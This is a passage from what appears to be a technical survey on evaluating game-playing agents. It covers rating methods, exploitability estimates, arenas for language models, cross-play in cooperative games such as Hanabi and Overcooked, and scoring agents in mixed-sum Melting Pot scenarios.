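The weights also depend on who is in the pool, since a weakness doesn't count against an agent unless another agent exploits it. Balduzzi and colleagues call the method harsh and note that it takes control away from the user. They applied a version of it to 20 Atari agents and 54 single-player games, treating the games as opponents, and human players tied with the best agents. *Agent57* and its successors have since made that result out of date. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a more lasting objection: the equilibrium may put its weight on only a few games, which discards most of the data. It also criticises multidimensional Elo, a second proposal by Balduzzi and colleagues, which gives each agent extra numbers to describe its place in cycles. Multidimensional Elo predicted all three Go pairings correctly,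 but adding copies of an agent can still distort the ratings.

### Ratings since 2024

Some newer methods treat results as votes. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives an example with five votes on three agents. Two voters rank them A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival in three of the five votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But A wins seven of its ten pairwise comparisons and C only six, so Elo puts A first. The paper's method adjusts the ratings to reduce the number of pairs they order differently from the votes, and it puts C first. The better ranking depends on the purpose, because A is never ranked last and C is last twice. A pure cycle like rock, paper, scissors has no Condorcet winner.

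*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested how well several of these methods handle copies of agents. It added eight clones to a pool of eight agents and measured how accurately each method ranked the originals. Errors generally rose, especially in the top three places.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the equilibrium idea to any number of players, including in games that are not purely competitive. Nash equilibria are hard to compute in such games, and there may be many with no obvious way to choose between them. The paper therefore uses a looser kind of equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of agents, one for each manager to send, from a distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is an equilibrium if no manager would gain on average by ignoring the draws and always sending the same agent.

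An agent's deviation rating is what its manager would gain by always sending it:

r(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [G(a′, a₋ₚ) − G(a)],

where σ(a) is the probability of drawing the combination *a*, G is the payoff to manager *p*, and a₋ₚ is the other managers' part of the draw. At an equilibrium, no rating can be above zero. Many distributions qualify, so the method makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes it, does the same for the next largest, and continues until every agent has a rating. Copies make no difference, and in two-player zero-sum games the result equals Nash averaging apart from a constant.

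Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to language models' scores on 18 groups of tasks from August 2024. Elo and a plain average gave almost the same ratings, whereas deviation ratings tied four models for first place, each strongest on a different task. The models are long out of date, but such ties are typical of a method that does not rank agents that are good at different things. They may disappoint a reader who wants to know which agent to use.

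*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lets the equilibrium vary with the kind of situation. Like the other methods, it compares only the agents it has data on, so its ratings don't account for opponents that haven't been built yet.

### Exploitability

Exploitability asks about that missing opponent. It is how much a best response gains against a policy, beyond what it would get against perfect play. In symbols, the exploitability of a policy π is

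max over π′ of E[R(π′, π)] − v,

where R(π′, π) is the return of an opponent using π′, and v is what that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. In a symmetric zero-sum game v is 0. Take a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The best response is always to play paper, which earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game, so the exploitability is 0.1. It is 0 for a player who chooses each a third of the time, and 1 for one who always plays rock.

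Calculating exploitability exactly means going through every way the game could unfold, which is infeasible for a video game. But once a tester freezes the agent, its opponent faces a single-agent problem, so the tester can train that opponent with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained opponent is called an exploiter, and its winnings are an estimate of exploitability.

The estimate is only a lower bound, because a true best response does at least as well as any exploiter. If an exploiter wins 90% of games, the agent can lose at least 90%, but if it wins only 50%, a better algorithm or longer training might still have found a weakness. For the same reason, two agents' estimates are comparable only if the exploiters had the same algorithm, settings and amount of training. Even then, one agent may score better because its play is harder to learn from rather than because it has fewer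 weaknesses.

Testers can check their exploiter on games small enough to solve. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) found that its method, which combines learning with search, converged to the exact exploitability in small games. In large games, the method learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go.

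Poker research shows how far a lower bound on an agent's exploitability can fall short of the true value. Local best response, a quick method for computing such a bound, looks only a move or two ahead and needs the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) a hand. According to *DeepStack* (2017), the programs from the annual computer poker competition lost about four times as much to local best response. Those programs had worked out their play on a simplified version of the game, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes their weakness to translating real bets into the simplified ones. Local best response found no weakness in DeepStack itself and lost more than 0.35 big blinds a hand to it. *DeepStack* rightly concludes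 that either the agent is much harder to exploit than those programs or finding its weaknesses takes deeper lookahead.

The poker benchmark *OpenHoldem* (2020) also includes a stronger test, in which a learning agent trains against a frozen agent and then plays it repeatedly.

### What FightLadder found

Li and colleagues evaluated agents with both Elo and exploiters on *Street Fighter II*, with Ryu fighting Ryu. They compared five PPO-based training methods, each starting from an agent that had trained against the hardest built-in Ryu.

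- In independent learning, each side's agent trains against the other's latest version.
- Two-timescale learning is the same, except that one side learns in much smaller steps, which helps convergence in theory.
- In fictitious self-play, an agent meets opponents drawn evenly from all earlier versions.
- Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, draws earlier versions with the probabilities of the equilibrium between them, much as Nash averaging weights them.
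- League training, the method behind AlphaStar, adds agents whose only job is to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole population.

Li and colleagues trained separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. They rated the best five agents on each side from each method, along with the built-in players. To measure exploitability, they froze each method's highest-rated agent and trained a PPO exploiter against it three times. The table lists left-side agents first.

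| Method | Training steps, in millions | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two-timescale PPO | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Practice against the built-in player only | – | – | 0.99 / 0.99 |
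| Built-in player | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

The last column gives the exploiter's win rate. An agent with no weaknesses would score 0.5, and none comes close. The league's left-side agent has 600 more points than the independent learner's, which would give it a 97% chance of winning if the two could meet. Yet their exploiters won 94% and 96% of their matches, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Among the right-side agents, PSRO's is 598 points ahead of the two-timescale agent, and their exploiters won 88% and 90%. Results in FootsiesGym, a simpler fighting environment for research, show similar mismatches between head-to-head strength and exploitability.

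All these estimates are lower bounds, so better exploiters could only raise them. The Elo comparison is less reliable because league training had about 14 times as many steps as independent learning, although Li and colleagues trained the independent agents until their ratings levelled off. Each rating in the table is also the highest of five, which favours methods whose agents vary a lot.

The top-rated method differs by side, with league training 420 points ahead on the left and PSRO 14 points ahead on the right. The league agent on the left is the only trained agent rated above the built-in player on its own side. The built-in player is rated 146 points higher on the right than on the left, though it presumably runs the same program on both sides. Either the game favours the right, or the left-side trained agents that the built-in player faced there were weaker as a group. Li and colleagues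 suggest unstable training, variation between populations and the way the ratings are calculated as possible causes.

Swapping sides would help separate these explanations, but it requires agents that can play on both. Saadat and Zhao made this possible in Atari games by exchanging the two players' data in memory, and in a fighting game a tester could try mirroring the picture. Each pair of agents could then play every match twice, once on each side. If the right-hand player still won more often, the game itself would be the cause. Without such a test, results from one side can't show which training method is better.

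Li and colleagues also let people play against the agents. The agents defended sensibly when attacked, but people beat them fairly consistently with a simple routine of crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moment. A person can find this kind of weakness in minutes, without a training run, and can describe it. Human tests are hard to standardise, though, and Li and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how often they won.

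These experiments date from 2024 and cover one character in one game, so they do not show what current methods could do. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a dissertation by one of the FightLadder researchers, reprints the study and its evaluation methods.

### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee makes low exploitability worth having. With three players, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the rewards still sum to a constant.

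In the game Matching, two of three players can agree on A or B and shut out the third. "Everyone chooses A" is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone gets nothing, and "everyone chooses B" is an equilibrium for the same reason. A player who follows the first equilibrium while the other two follow the second earns 0, although all three are playing equilibrium policies.

Choosing at random is the safest policy, but against two opponents who always agree with each other, it earns a third of the prize half the time and nothing otherwise. This averages 1/6 of the prize, half a fair share, and no policy can guarantee more.

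With three or more players, it is also unclear what an exploiter should do. A single exploiter that maximises its own reward may take it from the third player and leave the tested agent no worse off. Two cooperating exploiters can push the agent down to its guaranteed minimum reward, but that measures its resistance to collusion, which may never arise in normal play. A tester therefore has to say who the other players are, whether they cooperate, and whose reward they are trying to change. Deviation ratings still work because they need only the results of matches in a pool, but they offer no protection against players outside it.

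Unequal roles also make ranking harder. Game Arena includes Werewolf, where two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers, two of whom have special powers. In 500 trial games with one model playing every part, the villagers won 73% under standard rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules until the villagers won 57%. A model's win rate still depends on which roles it draws, so they used a game-theoretic rating that estimates its contribution in each role separately. Some models with middling ratings hurt their team when they played the Seer, who learns other players' roles and has to persuade the village without becoming a target.

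### Arenas for language models

Public arenas now use these methods to compare language models. One is Game Arena, run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind. Its first report covers models available in February 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to the results. In two-player poker, each pair played 20,000 hands. They played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, so that neither could benefit from better cards. Each model played about 180,000 hands in all, compared with about 3,800 in PokerBattle, a 2025 online tournament.

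The poker results show how much an agent's average winnings depend on its opponents. Grok 4 finished third of ten, winning 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak opponents, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, which finished last. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher. Removing one weak model from the pool could change the order of the others.

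By November 2026 the arena had ten games and 39 models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined 147,015 matches into one Elo scale that weights every game equally. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. Its 63-point lead over Argon gives it a 59% chance of winning an average game between them.

Playing position also affects results. The first player can always force a win in Four in a Row, and first players won 62% of 2,424 recorded games of Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves. The arena therefore has each pair of agents play from both positions, with the same random starting conditions.

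Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their scale assumes each agent has a single strength that holds across opponents and games. Their own data cast doubt on this assumption. In an earlier version of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were four points apart, yet Opus won their match-ups in all the board games except chess, while Sol won in poker and bargaining. The researchers' separate ratings for each game show such differences but would not show a cycle within one game.

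This is more of a concern because, to save money, they use a program that schedules fewer matches for a pair once the fitted ratings indicate with high confidence which model is stronger. This cut the number of matches by about 60%, but the program could stop testing a pair in which the lower-rated model usually wins. Plomecka and colleagues checked the method against a complete round-robin only in chess, where it reproduced the order almost perfectly. Poker or bargaining would be a harder test, because success there depends more on the particular opponent.

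Neither report includes exploitability among its main results, likely in part because of cost. A 100-hand poker match costs about $35 in model use, and an exploiter might need many thousands of matches. The quick method from poker research also requires the agent's action probabilities, which a tester would have to estimate by asking the model for a move many times in the same position.

Researchers have begun to measure how much an opponent can exploit an agent in smaller games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses matching pennies with unequal prizes, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. For each prompt, it uses half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best choice, then tests that choice on the other half. This opponent earned 16% more than it would at equilibrium against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked seventh of 39 in the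 arena, and 56% more against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models could use a randomising tool, the gains fell to 7% and 14%. Much of the weakness therefore came from difficulty producing random choices.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) generated 50 new card and betting games and solved 27 of them exactly. Five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. Breaking even is limited evidence of skill, since in rock-paper-scissors a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an equilibrium player, who chooses at random. *GENSTRAT* therefore also calculates how much a best response would gain, which is only about 0.06 chips a deal against the leading models, although they rarely randomise as an equilibrium player would. The calculation assumes that the model plays its other moves perfectly, so it could miss weaknesses that build up over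 several moves. The models differ most in the hardest of the 50 games, but these are too large to solve on one machine, so only matches between models can rank them there.

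## How should cooperative agents be tested with unfamiliar partners?

In a cooperative game, an agent is more likely to struggle because its partner plays equally well but differently than because the partner exploits its weaknesses. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two players choose A, B or C at the same time, without talking, and both receive the reward in the table.

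| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in the rules favours A over B, so agents that train together settle on one by chance and then earn the maximum of 2 every time. Suppose two of four training runs end on A and the other two on B. All four teams score 2 in self-play. Cross-play pairs players from different runs, which we can do in 12 ways if we count who sits where. Four of these pairings agree and earn 2, and the other eight earn −2, so the average is (4 × 2 − 8 × 2)/12 = −0.67. With many more runs it would approach 0. A team that always chose C would score only 1 in self-play, but would still earn 1 with a partner from any of the runs.

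The scores come from a cross-play matrix. Let J(*i*, *j*) be the return when the agent from run *i* takes the first seat and the agent from run *j* the second. For *S* runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages as

SP = (1/S) Σᵢ J(*i*, *i*) and XP = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(*i*, *j*) over all *i* ≠ *j*.

The gap SP − XP, here 2.67, shows how much a team's score depends on habits that only its own members share.

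Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this into a research problem they call zero-shot coordination. Agents built separately by different designers must play together without any practice. The designers may agree beforehand on a learning algorithm but not on what the agents will do. Their algorithm, Other-Play, is self-play in which one partner's game is randomly relabelled in ways that leave the rules unchanged. In the example, A and B swap names for one player half the time. An agent that always chooses A then averages 0 and one that chooses C earns 1, so Other-Play learns C. The method works only if someone can list the game's symmetries in advance.

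### Hanabi

The best-known test of this kind is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to point out all of one partner's cards of a given colour or number. Every card in a stack scores a point, for a maximum of 25. A card played out of order costs one of the team's three lives, and a team that loses all three scores 0.

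In Hanabi, the team starts with eight tokens, uses one for each hint, and regains one for each discard or completed stack. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that this allows at most 29 hints a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards that the team needs. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than it literally says. If a partner uses an early hint to point out a single red card, even beginners in their first game guess that the card is playable now, since the hint would otherwise be a waste.

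Learning agents also develop signals, but often with arbitrary meanings. Bard and colleagues found one agent that gave colour hints to mean that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. They tested every pairing of eleven agents, ten from separate runs of one algorithm and one trained with another. Each agent averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of them.

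Hu and colleagues measured the gap for four training methods, using 12 agents for each. The base method was SAD, at the time the strongest learning algorithm for Hanabi. Two of the methods added a task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable. Other-Play relabelled the colours, which the rules treat alike.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
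|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The methods' self-play scores lie within 0.16 points of each other, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20, so choosing a method by its self-play score would have amounted to choosing at random.

A simpler method has since nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained ordinary IPPO agents with a large entropy bonus, which rewards random choices and so stops the agents from committing early to a convention that happens to work. After training, the agents always take their preferred action. In the card game Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree left the agents playing very badly.

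### People, and models of people

Testing an agent with other runs of its own algorithm is a weak substitute for testing it with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The agent trained with Other-Play averaged 15.75 points with them, and the best published self-play agent averaged 9.15. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs that differed only in their random seed. People lost all three lives in 85% of their games with it. The researchers let them keep their points when that happened, so the average would have been much lower under the official rules.

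Such tests are small and expensive. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. The winning agent averaged 16.5 points, about four more than the previous best, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). With only two games per person and agent, the scores depend a lot on how the deck was shuffled.

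Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, replaced human players with models of them. They trained networks to imitate players in more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live. Networks trained only to imitate play badly in positions that people rarely reach, and two copies playing together lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games. The researchers then trained the networks further in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human moves, which cut such losses to 0.1% or less. The finished models still predicted a person's next move correctly 63% of the time. Nobody had yet tested them in live games with people, a step that Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation.

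At the time, DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose every move itself, averaged only 9.9 points with these models, even after reading the human players' conventions. Agents now do far better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of the game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The language model could test each draft only against copies of itself, but was told to write a program that does well with independently written partners. In some runs it also received a description of the conventions. The researchers then trained neural networks in self-play with a bonus for choosing the program's moves.

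They tested all of these with the models of human play and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program that follows the basic conventions of the same online community. The table gives average scores in two-player games. Off-Belief Learning, a method from 2021, trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which discourages private codes.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With models of human play | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
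|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, with conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

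High-entropy IPPO agents coordinate almost perfectly with one another, but do no better than plain IPPO agents when paired with the models of human play. Their training runs all found the same conventions, but not the ones people use. Off-Belief Learning and the program written from the rules alone score nearly the same with the models of human play, but almost ten points apart with the bot. A suite with only one kind of outside partner would have missed one of these differences.

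The agents in the last two rows knew their partners' conventions in advance, so their scores measure something slightly different from zero-shot coordination. This is reasonable to test, because human players often agree on conventions too, but it needs its own ranking. The 2020 club evening is also worth repeating with these agents, since every score in the last two columns comes from using a program in place of a person.

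### Why agents failed in Overcooked

Since 2019, researchers have tested how agents work with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks on a small grid fetch onions and plates, cook soup and deliver it for a shared reward. Many agents do badly with new partners, and researchers usually took this as a failure of coordination. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that agents do badly simply because a new partner leads them into situations they have never seen.

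Agents can fail with unfamiliar partners even when they have no convention to agree on, as a simple button game shows. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and the animal determines which one lights. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob can name the animal whichever button Alice presses, without any prior agreement. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with new Alices, because each had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

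Gessler and colleagues then trained ten agents in self-play on each of the five original Overcooked kitchens. They trained a second group of ten the same way, except that each episode began from a position that had come up when members of that group were paired with each other. No agent trained with an agent from another run.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Varied starting positions: self-play / cross-play |
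|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Two kitchens had no meaningful gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination, varied starting positions shrank the gap from 61 points to 8, which strongly supports the simpler explanation, that agents struggle in unfamiliar positions. The gap fell from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, but the experiment can't show whether private conventions or further unfamiliar positions account for what remains. The starting positions also came from the partners used in the final test. This is fine for diagnosing the cause of the gap, but it makes the method's scores too optimistic as a forecast of performance with real strangers.

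OvercookedV2 makes private information matter, a change that also showed up in Tessera and colleagues' audit. Each cook sees only nearby squares, there are several ingredients, and the game draws the recipe at random and displays it where only one of the cooks may be able to see it. Three pairs of new kitchens differ in how the informed cook can pass the recipe on:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, at a small cost in points.
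- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, the informed cook can only show what to make by starting to make it.

The next table shows cross-play scores, which can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. The last column comes from Chirra and colleagues, who had Claude Fable 5.1 write programs for the same kitchens.

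| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Varied starting positions | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 196 |
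| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 203 |

The ordinary agents scored between 145 and 195 in self-play, so they had learned the game. Varied starting positions raised the cross-play score in five of the six kitchens, but four scores stayed below zero and all six stayed well below the self-play scores. As the designers had intended, unfamiliar situations were therefore not the main problem in these kitchens. The designers concluded that the kitchens where cooks must form a code during play would need fundamentally new methods. About a year and a half later, general-purpose coding agents beat every earlier method in all six kitchens.

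Shared background may explain some of this cooperation, because two runs of one language model were trained on the same texts and may therefore choose the same signals. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to name the six kitchens, GPT-6 Astra could not name any, while both Claude models named them all. No model could redraw any of the kitchens exactly. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, with Astra and Fable the best pair, and the programs stayed compatible in two kitchens invented for the study. Memorised solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation. A shared understanding of what actions mean may well be part of it, but people also rely on that when they cook with a stranger.

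The instructions also mattered. When told to maximise self-play instead, the stronger models had higher self-play scores and a wider gap between self-play and cross-play. A self-play benchmark can therefore do more damage when agents are better at optimising.

### What to publish with a cooperative suite

Papers on cooperative games should report the whole cross-play matrix alongside its average. An average of zero may mean that every pair fails, or that half the pairs play perfectly and the other half undermine each other, as in the example with A and B. The matrix also shows when a single run is bad. In the Hanabi experiment, leaving out one of the 12 agents raised the cross-play score of SAD with Other-Play by three points.

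Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yokai tend to cluster around several values, so a handful of runs can miss some of the clusters. They trained eight runs for each version of their algorithm, at up to nine hours a run. They also point out that the usual error bars are wrong when every agent plays every other, because one weak agent lowers many scores at once and the scores are therefore not independent. They fix this by counting each run in only one pairing when estimating the error.

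They also tested whether cross-play between runs can stand in for true zero-shot coordination, in which separate teams implement an algorithm independently. They created 22 versions of Other-Play by varying details such as the network and the learning rate schedule. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The small difference is reassuring, but the test covers one algorithm in one game, and they had first discarded the 11 versions that played poorly in self-play.

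With three or more players, the designer has to decide who fills the other seats. Bard and colleagues advise filling them all with copies of one partner, so that the agent under test isn't penalized when partners unfamiliar with each other coordinate badly. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) instead seats agents from three different runs in three-player Hanabi and finds this harder, with Other-Play agents scoring 17.36, compared with 23.98 in self-play. Either choice is defensible, but scores from the two setups aren't comparable.

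The suite should come with partners that its users did not train, or with a program that makes them. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) trains candidate partners with extra rewards for particular behaviours, then picks a set that calls for different responses. With hand-written partners, the tester also knows exactly what they are doing. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), people and AI agents play The Mind, a game in which two players must put down numbered cards in ascending order without talking or taking turns. Their partners are programs that follow different known strategies, so testers can trace a poor result to a kind of partner.

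Gessler and colleagues' finding suggests three tests that together separate unfamiliar situations from unfamiliar conventions.

| Starting position | Partner | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Copy of the agent | The agent hasn't learned the game |
| Midway through a game between other agents | Copy of the agent | It can't handle unfamiliar situations |
| Usual | Agent from elsewhere | Unfamiliar situations, unfamiliar conventions or a weak partner |

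An agent that passes the first two tests and fails the third with a competent partner probably has a problem with conventions. If the agent has a memory, the tester must also give it the moves that led to the midway position, or it will start without the information its partner has already signalled.

### Can researchers overfit to the partners?

Researchers can overfit to a fixed set of test partners even if their agents never train with them. A lab that checks its score after every change will keep the changes that suit those particular partners, and after a few years the partners are no longer really unfamiliar. This is the strongest reason against relying on a fixed set.

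Dizdarević and colleagues keep their models of human players on a server. Entrants register an experiment beforehand and get a key for one run of 1,000 games, and the only human data they can train on is a public sample of 3,079 games. This setup makes it much harder to tune agents to the partners, but the benchmark depends on someone keeping the server running and applying the same limits to everyone. Chirra and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the benchmark's, test dozens of policies with 1,024 games for each pairing, far more than one entry allows.

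Keeping the test partners secret also doesn't make them representative of the people an agent will play with. These models are all based on games from one online community with its own written conventions, and a family at a kitchen table may play quite differently. Chirra and colleagues make a similar complaint about generated populations, whose partners can be varied and new to the agent without resembling anyone it will ever meet. A generator can at least produce a fresh set of partners for every test, though a determined laboratory could learn the patterns in its output as well.

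A suite could combine these methods, with public partners for development, hidden partners for the published score, and occasional sessions with people to check that the score still predicts how well agents cooperate with them. The organisers could also replace the hidden partners every year or so and rerun the old entries. Entries whose scores drop much more than the rest were probably fitted to the old partners.

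## How should agents be scored in mixed-sum games?

The worst-case score suits two-player competitive games and the shared return suits cooperative ones, but neither works in mixed-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the rewards that Leibo and colleagues use in one of their Melting Pot games, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0.

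Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and the worst-case rule also leads to it, yet each player would earn three times as much if both cooperated. An agent told to maximise the group's return instead cooperates every time, so it earns nothing from a partner who always defects.

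The table shows four ways a long match could go, with average rewards per round.

| Course of the match | Player 1 | Player 2 | Group average | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 always defects, player 2 always cooperates | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| They take turns defecting against each other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 1's own return is highest when it exploits player 2 in every round, which earns it one point more than mutual cooperation and leaves player 2 with three fewer. The group average is the same whether player 1 always exploits player 2 or the players take turns exploiting each other, so it doesn't distinguish the two. An equality score does, but it also gives the highest rating to mutual defection, the worst result for the group.

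Leibo and colleagues calculate equality as

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ),

where *m* is the number of players and rᵢ is player *i*'s return, with negative returns set to zero. Q is 1 when everyone earns the same. They write that it is 0 when only one player earns anything, but the formula gives 1/m, which is 0.5 for two players.

A fourth measure, sustainability, matters in games where players can use up a resource. Researchers often define it as the average time at which players collect rewards. Suppose two groups each pick 100 apples in 1,000 steps. One strips the orchard in the first 100 steps, at an average time of about 50, and the other picks steadily, at an average time of about 500. Both groups get the same return, but only the second would still have apples to pick if the episode went on.

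Adding up returns also assumes that a point is worth the same to every player. If a designer multiplied player 1's rewards by ten, the group total would favour outcomes that suited player 1, although the game was otherwise unchanged.

### Familiar world, unfamiliar company

Melting Pot tests how well agents get on with strangers. Its designers start with a substrate, which is their word for the map, the objects and the rules of a game without its players. They then train a background population, a set of agents with chosen habits, and put it into the substrate. The result is a scenario:

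substrate + background population = scenario.

Researchers can train their own agents, called the focal population, on the substrate by any method and for any length of time. These agents meet the background population only in the test, and they do not learn during it. They already know the map and the rules, so a sharp drop in their score probably comes from playing with unfamiliar agents.

To run a scenario, the tester draws a policy at random from the focal population for each focal seat. Let *N* be the number of players and *m* the number of focal ones, and let cᵢ be 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if it belongs to the background. The score is the focal per-capita return,

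R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where the sum runs over all *N* players and E[Rᵢ] is player *i*'s expected return. If three focal players earn 10, 20 and 30 in a seven-player game, the score is 20, whether the four background players earn 50 each or nothing.

The random draw works against teams of specialists. A laboratory might train one agent to gather food and another to guard it, but the tester could then draw three guards. Scenarios come in three modes:

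- In resident mode, focal players are the majority, and the question is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the habits of the others.
- In universalisation mode, there is no background population, and the tester puts copies of one focal policy in every seat.

Leibo and colleagues explain the modes using the example of a self-driving car maker, who can't know whether its cars will be rare on the road or soon outnumber all others. Universalisation mode, in which copies of one agent fill every seat, reveals agents that have specialised in part of a task. In a game about running two chemical cycles, agents trained with the algorithm OPRE did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but badly in this mode, because some had learned to rely on others to do part of the work.

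The designers train most background agents by rewarding the behaviour they want, such as cleaning or attacking, and combine simple behaviours with short if-then scripts. They then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that don't behave as planned. Partners with known habits would also have helped explain why self-play agents failed in *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor*, where Terry and colleagues used only a random partner.

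### Two substrates: a dirty river and a shrinking orchard

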